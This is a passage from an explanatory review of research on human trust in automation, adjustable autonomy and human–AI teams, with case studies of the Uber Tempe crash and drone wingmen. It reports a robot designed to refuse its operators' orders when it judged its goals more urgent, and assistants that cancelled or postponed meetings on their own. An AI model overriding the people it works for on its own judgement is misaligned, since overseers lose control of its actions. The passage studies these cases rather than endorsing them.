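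Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each trial. For each person, the model learned from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which Guo and Yang had simplified to use the same data. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. But some people's trust fluctuated in ways the model could not predict, and four people reported almost no trust throughout.

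Later work suggests that the asymmetry varies between people. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) studied 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors and reported each rise or fall in their trust. The researchers fitted separate equations for performance above and below expectation and grouped similar people. About a third were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, 8% showed the reverse, and the other 59% fell near the dividing line. This grouping was based only on how long trust persisted from one moment to the next. In the middle group, the fitted response to disappointing performance was still nearly three times as strong as the response to good performance, so probably more than a third of people react more to failure.

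Guo and Yang's model also assumes constant reliability, which is a more serious limit for design. For the machine that is right 90% of the time in good conditions and 60% in bad ones, the model would combine all successes and failures into a single level of trust, but a person who learned to rely on the machine only in good conditions would need at least two levels.

### What raises trust, and when it is too high

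*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled experiments that tested how changing a factor affected trust. Across 30 studies, the average effect was *g* = 0.48. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, so 0.48 means that the average person in the higher-trust group trusted the machine more than about 68% of the other group did. The average effect was 0.53 for factors related to the automation and 0.49 for factors related to the person. The gap was wider in correlational studies, where the average correlations were 0.41 for the automation and 0.16 for the person. Too few studies examined surroundings, such as risk or time pressure, to calculate an effect.

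These figures measure how much people trust machines, not whether that trust was deserved. The lack of data on surroundings is unfortunate because surroundings can greatly affect reliance.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 people follow a guide robot through a building. The robot navigated badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 followed the robot as it led the way out. According to CBS News, the researchers thought people saw the robot as an authority figure in a stressful situation, since participants in simulations without an emergency had been less willing to trust a faulty robot.

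People who had just watched the robot fail still relied on it, although a model that updates trust from past performance would have predicted that they trusted it less. But following the robot doesn't show that they trusted it, since they may have been unable to think of anything better or have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. The experiment is strong evidence that a recent failure may not stop people from relying on a robot, and weaker evidence about what they felt. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024), a talk by one of the original researchers, still reported that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations.

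### Do people and AI do better together?

If people relied on machines selectively, a team should often beat both the person and the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

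Human-AI combinations outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person received the AI's output and made the final decision.

Two tasks from one study help explain the pattern. They used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both.

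| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who followed the AI on a random 78% of hotel reviews and their own judgement on the rest would also score 69%, so the result gives no sign that participants could tell when the AI was wrong. In the bird task, no random mixture of answers that were 81% and 73% accurate could produce 90%, so participants must have been choosing well between their own answers and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice on it.

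This comparison is a hard test for the combination, because it is only known afterwards whether the person or the AI was better alone, and picking the higher of two measured scores slightly favours whichever was lucky. The results are also dated, since most of the experiments used AI that could not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The combination again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence.

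Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, but it fits the 2024 finding, because a person who does not have to approve every answer has fewer chances to overrule a correct one. Current models are much stronger than those in most of these experiments, so if human-AI combinations still do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person, having a person check every decision will reduce accuracy on more and more tasks. There may be other reasons to have a person check, such as legal requirements or the need for someone to be accountable for the result.

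Results are more hopeful when people converse with an AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. The stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 71% alone, and people using it scored higher than that. The weaker model scored 39% alone, but people using it still gained about 16 percentage points over working alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers.

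Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who had received fixed advice with an explanation but could not reply. On every question where the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to take it. Being able to question the AI may explain the difference between the two sets of results, although the tasks and systems also differed.

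The conversations also showed that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill at working with AI could not be predicted from how well they did alone. People got more from the AI if they were better at working out what information it had, but these people were no better at solving problems alone.

### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

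Designers can try to help people judge a machine by showing more of how it works. The best-known scheme is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to what a machine should display:

1. Its goals, status and current plan. A search robot's screen might show that it is heading for the stairwell with 60% of its battery left.
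2. Its reasons. The screen adds that rubble blocks the corridor and that the heat sensor has detected something upstairs.
3. What it predicts and how uncertain it is. The screen adds an arrival time and a 30% chance of losing radio contact.

In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues, people directed uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. The backup was sometimes better. People chose between the plans more accurately and trusted the agent more as the display added the agent's reasons and then its predictions with their uncertainty. They did not report a heavier workload. This is the right sort of test because it checks whether people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice.

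Broader evidence is less encouraging. Across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well the human and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. The 2026 update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but explanations could produce such gains by persuading people to follow an AI that outperforms them, without improving their judgement.

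Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason for the weak results. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session, 30 trials and no practice. Human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when participants received explanations without this feedback (*g* = −0.31). They tended to do better when participants received both (*g* = 0.30), though the interval from −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero.

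None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies might account for the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation. If a robot reports that it identified a survivor from a warm shape, the operator learns how it reached its answer. But the operator needs to hear what the rescuers found in the room to learn whether warm shapes are a reliable sign of survivors in that building. During a real mission that news may arrive hours later or not at all, so it is more practical to provide it in training exercises.

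### Repairing trust, or keeping it sufficient

An apology can restore some of the trust that a robot loses by making a mistake. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured this on two construction tasks. In one, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 points after the robot delivered materials successfully and displayed a happy face, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. After the robot apologised and displayed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. On the other task, the apology recovered 38%.

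Other methods of repairing trust have had mixed results. Webb and Hunt cite a review that found that apologies work better soon after a failure and that explanations work less well after a serious failure. No method was clearly best.

A larger problem is that an apology doesn't make the robot more reliable. If people trusted it too much before the failure, restoring that trust would mean they trust it too much again. Repairing trust makes sense only when it has fallen below what the robot's reliability warrants, for example because a rare fault occurred on the first day.

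Webb and Hunt propose a different aim called satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough. Trust needs to be sufficient for the task, and the amount required changes during a mission. Using a slow rover to map an empty building requires little trust, while flying an unreliable drone near civilians requires more than people are likely to have in it. If trust is too low for the task, the team can try to raise it, or lower the amount required by giving a person more control of the machine. If trust is too high, the machine can warn people about its limits.

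The proposal has a clear advantage over repair because it treats low trust as a reasonable response to a poor machine and adapts the work to it. But "sufficient" is ambiguous. The people who followed the evacuation robot trusted it enough to cooperate when they shouldn't have. The standard has to include how likely the machine is to be right in the present conditions, as well as whether people are willing to work with it.

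Webb and Hunt's framework is also still untested as a whole. It would have robots continuously estimate their teammates' trust and act when it drifted. Questionnaires would interrupt a dangerous mission, so the robots would have to infer trust from teammates' movement, reliance and physiology, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

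## Who should change a machine's autonomy during a task, and when?

Webb and Hunt suggest giving a person more control of a robot when people trust it too little for the job. If the operator makes that change during the task, they must first notice the need for it, perhaps while busy with something else. If the robot makes it, the operator may not realise who is now steering.

Adjustable autonomy includes all changes to a machine's autonomy during a task. Researchers have several names for its varieties, which are easiest to sort by who may start the change.

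| Who may start the change | Usual names | Example with a search robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person only | Adaptable automation, human-initiative control | The operator presses a button to take over the steering |
| The machine only | Adaptive automation, adaptive autonomy | The robot starts exploring by itself when the operator stops replying |
| Either | Mixed initiative | The operator can take the steering, and the robot can hand it over |

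"Sliding", "variable" and "dynamic" autonomy mean only that a machine's autonomy can change, so the reader has to check who changes it. "Adjustable autonomy" also has more than one meaning. *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) uses it for systems in which only the supervisor makes changes, while *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) uses it for a machine that varies its own autonomy, usually by passing a decision to a person.

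The person and the machine can also share the authority through suggestions and approvals. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* includes this arrangement among its options. For example, a robot might offer to take over the steering and wait for the operator to approve. The operator keeps the final say but has another message to answer, possibly when they are already overloaded.

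### What can change

The word "level" suggests a single dial, but designers can adjust at least four things.

The first is what the machine has permission to do. Scerri and colleagues built office assistants called Electric Elves. Each one rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for one user. Some users forbade their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Approval settings in today's software agents work similarly.

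Users of the Electric Elves could also oblige an assistant to take a particular action, whereas a ban can only stop it from taking one. For example, a search robot forbidden to dismiss warm shapes might still ignore them, but one obliged to report them has to send each one to the operator.

A person can change a machine's plan without changing its permissions. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. Operators can give the arms new objectives in ordinary language during the work, and can take control at any time.

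The share of control can change too. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, the operator can drive a robot directly, give it a task such as moving to a position, or let it pursue the mission's goals. The robots work by themselves where possible and drop to a lower level of autonomy when they need help. Control can also be mixed from moment to moment. In *SAPS* (2026), people try both blending their joystick commands with a trained model's and taking over from the model.

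### What should set off a change

If a machine is to change its own level of autonomy, its designers need to choose what triggers the change. The main candidates are critical events, poor performance, workload and elapsed time.

A critical event, such as a lost radio link, is usually easy to detect, but designers have to anticipate it. Poor performance is a more general sign of trouble, but it appears only after something has started to go wrong. A workload trigger could act earlier if the machine could measure workload reliably. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that researchers often describe workload as "too high or too low" but find it hard to make the idea concrete. Elapsed time is the simplest trigger, and it makes changes easy to predict, but those changes don't depend on what is happening in the task. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive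 automation on performance*, a study of dynamic control tasks, alternated control between person and computer for varying lengths of time.

Jessica Johnson's meta-analysis compared triggers for changing a machine's autonomy across 35 studies. Triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains. The paper gives no figures for this ranking, so it is only a suggestion. It fits experiments by Sauer and colleagues that Johnson cites, in which changes triggered by performance sometimes left people more tired and anxious than changes triggered by events or made by the people themselves. One reason may be that operators who have just made a mistake feel that the machine is correcting them.

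*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) says that automating whatever the machine can do whenever it can do it is a poor rule and may even harm the overall capacity to respond.

### When a machine should ask for a decision

Each Electric Elves assistant at first learned from examples which decisions to leave to its user. This failed because the assistant then waited indefinitely for an answer while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

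Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence that sets out who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens if they don't make it in that time. The machine compares strategies by their expected value, which is the quality of the eventual decision minus the harm caused by waiting for it.

In an invented example, a search robot has to decide whether to cross a damaged floor. Its own decision is worth 60 points on average and the operator's is worth 100. Each minute of waiting subtracts 4 points.

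- If the robot acts at once, it gets 60.
- If it asks and the mean wait is 5 minutes, it gets 100 − 4 × 5 = 80, so it should ask.
- If it asks and the mean wait is 12 minutes, it gets 100 − 4 × 12 = 52, so it should act.

The two options are equal when the mean wait is 10 minutes.

A robot that asks does not always need to set a deadline. Suppose that an answer is equally likely to come in any minute, however long the robot has already waited, and that the mean wait is 5 minutes. After 7 minutes of silence, the robot has lost 28 points that it cannot get back by acting. It can still expect to wait another 5 minutes, so from that moment on, waiting is still worth 80 points and acting is still worth 60.

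The same point holds for any deadline. If *m* is the mean wait and *q* is the chance that no answer arrives before the deadline, the robot waits *m*(1 − *q*) minutes on average, so

value with a deadline = (100 − 4*m*)(1 − *q*) + 60*q*

This is a weighted average of the value of waiting indefinitely and the value of acting at once, so it can never exceed the better of the two. With a mean wait of 5 minutes and a deadline of 5 minutes, *q* is 0.37 and the value is 73, less than the 80 for waiting. With a mean wait of 12 minutes and the same deadline, *q* is 0.66 and the value is 57, less than the 60 for acting at once. Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude from their general model that, with steady costs and a constant chance of an answer, a machine that was right to hand over a decision should not take it back.

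A deadline helps if the penalty for waiting increases over time. Suppose it rises from 4 to 20 points a minute after 10 minutes because a rescue crew is standing idle. Waiting beyond that point is worth 100 − 20 × 5 = 0 if the mean wait is 5 minutes, while acting is worth 60. Taking the decision back at 10 minutes makes the whole strategy worth 77, compared with 69 for waiting indefinitely.

A deadline also helps if an answer becomes less likely as the robot waits. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator never received the question, and otherwise the mean wait is still 5 minutes. As the silence continues, it becomes more likely that the message was lost. Waiting loses the robot 4 points a minute and an answer would gain it 40, so it should wait only while the chance of an answer is above 10% a minute. The chance falls to 10% after about seven minutes, when the message is as likely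 as not to have been lost. Both cases assume that neither party's decision gets better or worse with time.

The machine can also gain time by rearranging the work. In the idle-crew example, the robot could propose at the 10-minute mark that the crew search another room first, which would bring the loss from waiting back down to 4 points a minute for another 15 minutes. Waiting those 15 minutes and then acting is worth 79 points, so changing the plan is worthwhile if it loses less than 19 points. The Electric Elves did this by postponing meetings. They chose one long delay over dozens of short ones because each additional delay annoyed people more than the last.

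Ten people used the revised assistants in 2000. Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings and usually made at least half of the postponements themselves. Users replied in five minutes on average at their desks but took an hour on handheld devices, so the best strategy changed when somebody left the office. None of the earlier serious mistakes happened again.

That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the users included the system's designers. The method also needs numbers that are hard to obtain, especially the value of each party's decision. Scerri and colleagues found that small changes in these numbers usually made little difference to their own assistants but could make a large difference elsewhere. In their tests of random combinations of decision makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. However, those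 tests always assumed that the harm from waiting rose exponentially, which favours taking control back.

### How many robots one person can manage

Waiting does much less harm if a robot can do something useful in the meantime. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot stays productive without a person's attention. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use it to work out how much free time an operator has for other robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat neglect time as the measure of a robot's autonomy.

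The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long the person spends instructing it. In its simplest form,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot needs 30 seconds of instruction and then works alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time), one person can manage (30 + 120)/30 = 5 robots. Doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds raises this to 9. Halving the instruction time to 15 seconds does too, so a better control screen can help as much as a more capable robot.

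A robot that plans its own route can go longer without attention, but it may perform less well than one that a person steers carefully. Adjustable autonomy lets an operator manage this trade-off, for example by steering one robot through a difficult doorway while the others navigate on their own.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator moves between robots instantly and that no two robots need help at once. It also assumes that people deal with the robots in turn. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) had 23 people guide three simulated robots to a series of goals. In the most complicated maze, people who had to steer at least two robots by hand did better than a model of this kind predicted. They had stopped dealing with the robots in turn and instead spread them out, used whichever was nearest to a goal and ignored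 distant goals. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

### Comparing who starts the change

Hardin and Goodrich compared the three arrangements. Participants had ten minutes to supervise 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people and the contents of their backpacks, while also checking each item the searchers found. In one condition, the searchers chose where to look. In another, only the supervisor could change how independently the searchers worked. In the mixed-initiative condition, the supervisor could direct searchers, and those without orders chose their own areas.

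The first experiment, with 12 participants, showed no significant difference between the arrangements in the number of missing people found. For the second, with 18 participants, the researchers made the searchers slower and less likely to detect things so that human guidance would matter more. This time, the results differed between arrangements.

| Result in the second experiment | Searchers decide | Supervisor decides | Mixed initiative |
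|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
| Estimated probability of success | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
| Time the searchers spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time to check an item, in simulator steps | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Mixed initiative clearly beat leaving everything to the searchers, who covered a lot of ground but chose poor places to look. It found as many people as supervisor control did, and its main advantage over supervisor control was that it took less work. The statistical tests for probability of success compared all three arrangements at once, so they do not establish that mixed initiative was better than supervisor control on that measure. The first experiment also suggests that the choice of arrangement matters little when the machines can do the job well without guidance.

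Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, tested a robot that could refuse orders. Ten students each played the leader of a team on another planet. They had four minutes to measure rocks by doing multiplication problems and to have a simulated robot find a good spot to transmit the results from and then transmit them. In one condition the robot only followed commands, while in the other it weighed the importance and urgency of its goals. As time ran out in the second condition, finding a spot and transmitting became more urgent until they outranked obeying orders.

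Students sent their data in an average of 2.6 of 3 runs with the independent robot, compared with 0.8 for the obedient one, and they gave 54 commands instead of 80. They completed the same number of measurements with each robot and got slightly more right with the independent one (4.5 against 3.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08 on a one-tailed test). Nine of the ten students gave an order that the robot refused, yet they rated the two robots as equally disobedient and found the independent one more helpful.

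The gain in transmissions is unsurprising because the researchers programmed the robot to start transmitting before the deadline. The more useful finding is that people accepted the refusals, but the robot explained itself and was always right about what the mission needed. People might be less forgiving of a robot that refuses a good order.

*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) describes a University of Birmingham experiment on changes in autonomy that only the person could start. Participants guided a simulated robot through a maze and back. They used a joystick, clicked on destinations that the robot then drove to, or switched between the two methods at will. In one part of the maze, false sensor readings hampered the robot's own navigation. In another, participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was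 moving.

The researchers scored each run by its time in seconds plus 10 for every collision. The 23 people with usable data averaged 490 with the robot's own navigation alone, 454 with the joystick alone and 419 when they could switch between the two. Compared with the joystick alone, switching saved only 16 seconds of driving time, and the rest of the improvement came from having fewer collisions. The researchers had arranged for the person and the robot to have trouble in different places, and had trained everyone thoroughly. The experiment therefore shows that people can choose well when the right choice is fairly clear, but it does not test whether a machine could choose as well.

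In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied intermediate levels of automation and control that shifted between person and computer over time. According to Jessica Johnson, the level of automation had the main effect on the primary task, while periods of adaptive automation improved performance on a secondary monitoring task. This suggests that fixed levels and changes between them affect performance differently, and that the changes free some of people's attention.

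In Johnson's meta-analysis, the average gain from changing the division of work was *g* = 0.35 for performance (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and 0.50 for workload (0.25 to 0.75). But the comparison groups had either fixed automation or none, so part of the gain may have come from having automation rather than from changing it.

Newer work supports letting either the human or the machine start a change in autonomy. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a study in which people with different levels of expertise supervised robots in a simulator that used software and maps from a team in DARPA's underground robot competition. It concludes that operators need to be able to step in and robots need to be able to ask for help.

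### What each change costs

Every change in autonomy takes effort. The Birmingham participants rated their workload at 35 when the robot always navigated, 41 when they could switch, and 48 when they used the joystick throughout. Switching also reduces fan-out, because the operator needs time to work out what each robot has been doing. If that takes 15 seconds in the earlier example, each visit lasts 45 seconds instead of 30, and the operator can handle only three robots instead of five.

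Designers can reduce this effort by automating routine switches. *LAMS* (2025) uses a language model to choose which movements of a robot arm the joystick controls at each step. People made fewer manual switches with it than with fixed groups of movements or hand-written rules. Designers can also let the operator adjust a whole team at once. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 30 people planned routes for three robots that had to coordinate their arrival times. They found the work harder and produced riskier plans when they altered individual routes than when they adjusted the timing or the overall cost.

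Automatic switches can surprise people and cause mode errors, for example if the joystick suddenly controls the gripper instead of the elbow. The simplest remedy is to announce each change and give the reason, as Schermerhorn and Scheutz's robot did. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses touch signals in the operator's handles to show when the robot steps in, so the operator doesn't have to look away from the task. Signals don't make up for constant switching, however. Johnson describes a study in which people began to distrust a system that changed modes too often or for no clear reason.

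The human and the machine may also have different goals. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) warns that a robot that judges for itself which ground it can cross may override an operator's reasonable commands. An operator may know that a pile of rubble is firm when the robot's sensors indicate otherwise. It helps if the operator can override the robot quickly, and so do limits that the user sets in advance, like those in the Electric Elves, but neither guarantees a good decision. The supervisors in Hardin and Goodrich's study often sent searchers across the map when others were closer. It makes sense to give priority on each choice to whichever party has better information about it. The operator might pick the area, for example, and the software might pick the searcher.

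A machine tends to hand work back when the person is least ready for it, and this is the hardest problem to avoid. The handback happens because the situation has become difficult, and by then the person may have been out of the loop for some time. Leaving every change to the person creates the opposite problem. Chiou and colleagues point out that an operator may be too preoccupied to hand over control just when the machine should take it.

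An alert can help an operator notice that a robot has stopped, but the operator still has to find out why. In another of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments, 16 people did arithmetic while guiding a robot through a maze. They were slower to notice that the robot had stopped when it was following a planned path than when they were steering it. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

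A machine that asks for help early gives people time to respond. A robot that predicts trouble at a stairwell can send its question, with a picture and a suggestion, while it still has a corridor to search. It can also choose a safe place to wait. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so its designers need to decide what it will do if nobody answers.

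## Do the findings hold outside the laboratory?

In most of the experiments, volunteers worked with a simulated machine for an hour or two and knew that its failure would cause no serious harm. Drivers and programmers now supervise machines for months at a time with real consequences, and fighter pilots will soon do the same. The evidence on these three groups is uneven. For driving, there are dozens of studies and an unusually detailed accident report. For software agents, there are very large usage datasets, mostly from a company that sells the agents. For combat aircraft, there are news reports of demonstrations and officials' opinions.

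### Drivers who supervise a car

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. The table gives the average change, in standard deviations, when the automation was on.

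| Outcome | Change with automation on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Doing other tasks, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Doing other tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Doing other tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

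The weak fall in workload seen in the laboratory experiments did not reappear here. Supervising a car seems to be about as demanding as driving it, except in the five studies that gave people a second task in both modes. Participants in those studies rated manual driving as harder by 0.58 standard deviations, which fits the modest laboratory benefit for secondary tasks.

The clearest result is that drivers look away from the road more. The effect did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, although only 6 of the 17 samples came from roads. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where a driver may be checking what the automation is doing, so not all of them are signs of inattention. But glances elsewhere off the road also increased, by 0.40.

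The evidence for an increase in other tasks is much weaker. The increase came almost entirely from three simulator samples, and the seven road samples showed no reliable change. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that journals had published too few null results on workload and on other tasks, though not on glances. Drivers may differ in ways that the road average doesn't show. One road study of 32 people found no overall difference, but those who had used such systems before did more other tasks when the automation was on.

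The meta-analysis shows that not watching, one likely cause of poor recovery when the automation fails, occurs on real roads. It excluded studies only of drivers taking over control, so it does not show how well drivers cope with a failure or test the laboratory trade-off between better routine performance and worse recovery.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had the car's sensor records and a video of the operator's face.

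| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator could know | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph, with no detection yet | The operator looked down at the centre console | The operator |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside its path | Whatever was visible on the road; no alert | The operator, since the system registered no conflict |
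| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted that the object would stay still or move along the next lane | The same | The operator |
| 1.5 | Registered an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | The same | The system or the operator |
| 1.2 | Registered a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around, and began a one-second pause before any braking | The same; still no alert | Only the operator, by design |
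| About 1 | Continued the pause | The operator looked up at the road | The operator, with about a second left |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | The first warning of any kind | Nobody in time |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph | The pedestrian was directly ahead | Nobody in time |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and so treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

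Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system could increase its braking only gradually, and a rough calculation from the NTSB figures suggests that even without the pause, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Most of the useful time had passed while the system was misclassifying her, when an alert might have helped.

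The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the death. Uber's system switched it off, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. With the braking system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

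The operator had no way of knowing that the system was failing to interpret what was ahead. The tablet in the car displayed the route and the car's movement but not the system's interpretation of the road ahead, and it gave no more warning than it would have on an empty road. Still, the road was visible and lit, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

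According to phone records, the operator was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, for rarely checking on operators, and for having no adequate way to counter "automation complacency".

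Dekker and Hollnagel criticized the concept of complacency as circular. Their criticism applies less here, because the investigators had video of where the operator was looking and did not have to infer inattention from the crash. It is harder to establish that the automation caused the inattention, since people also use phones while driving manually and nobody can know what this operator would have done while driving an ordinary car.

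The accident closely matches two laboratory patterns. The machine handed over control when the person was least able to take it, and the person had no reason to look up because there had been no warnings. One crash cannot show how often this happens. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time, left the Volvo's own braking system on, and changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. Most of these changes make the system less dependent on one person staying alert.

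### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reports that two designs, the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, are in production. The Air Force expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control the drones from the air.

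Such a pilot has to fly a fighter and direct the drones at the same time. So far, pilots have directed drones mostly through a tablet-like touchscreen. The pilot must follow what the drones' sensors report, decide where to send them and take responsibility for what they shoot at. It is not clear how many drones each pilot will have, but past proposals range from three to eight.

The fan-out calculation for ground robots gives a rough idea of how long each drone would have to work alone with these numbers. Suppose each drone needs ten seconds of attention at a time, and the pilot can spare half their time from flying. Three drones take up 30 seconds of attention in every minute, so each has to work alone for 50 seconds. Eight drones take up 80 seconds in every 160, so each has to work alone for two and a half minutes. A lot can change in that time in air combat, and, as with ground robots,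 this is a best case.

Test flights have shown that the basic arrangement works: F-22 pilots have controlled an FQ-44 drone from the cockpit, and an MQ-20 drone in a mock combat mission. But sending commands to a drone is much less demanding than fighting while sending them. Trevithick gives no figures from these flights for pilots' workload, errors or awareness of what the drones were doing.

The closest measurements come from the simulator experiments with a remotely piloted aircraft crew and with an agent that recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles, but nobody in them also had to fly a fighter.

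The warning about overload is an official's judgement, given without measurements. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, told a conference that the service could end up "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything, and that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in general. He has little obvious reason to exaggerate a problem in a programme his own office oversees, and his view agrees with the research on workload and attention.

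Cropsey's remedy is more doubtful. He wants the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate. To make this possible, software has to filter and interpret the sensor data before the pilot sees it. That carries the risk seen in the air traffic control experiment, where people missed conflicts once the highlighting failed. The pilot would still need some way to tell when the software has left out something important. An engineer can test whether pilots notice such an omission by making the software leave something important out in a simulator.

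### Programmers and their agents

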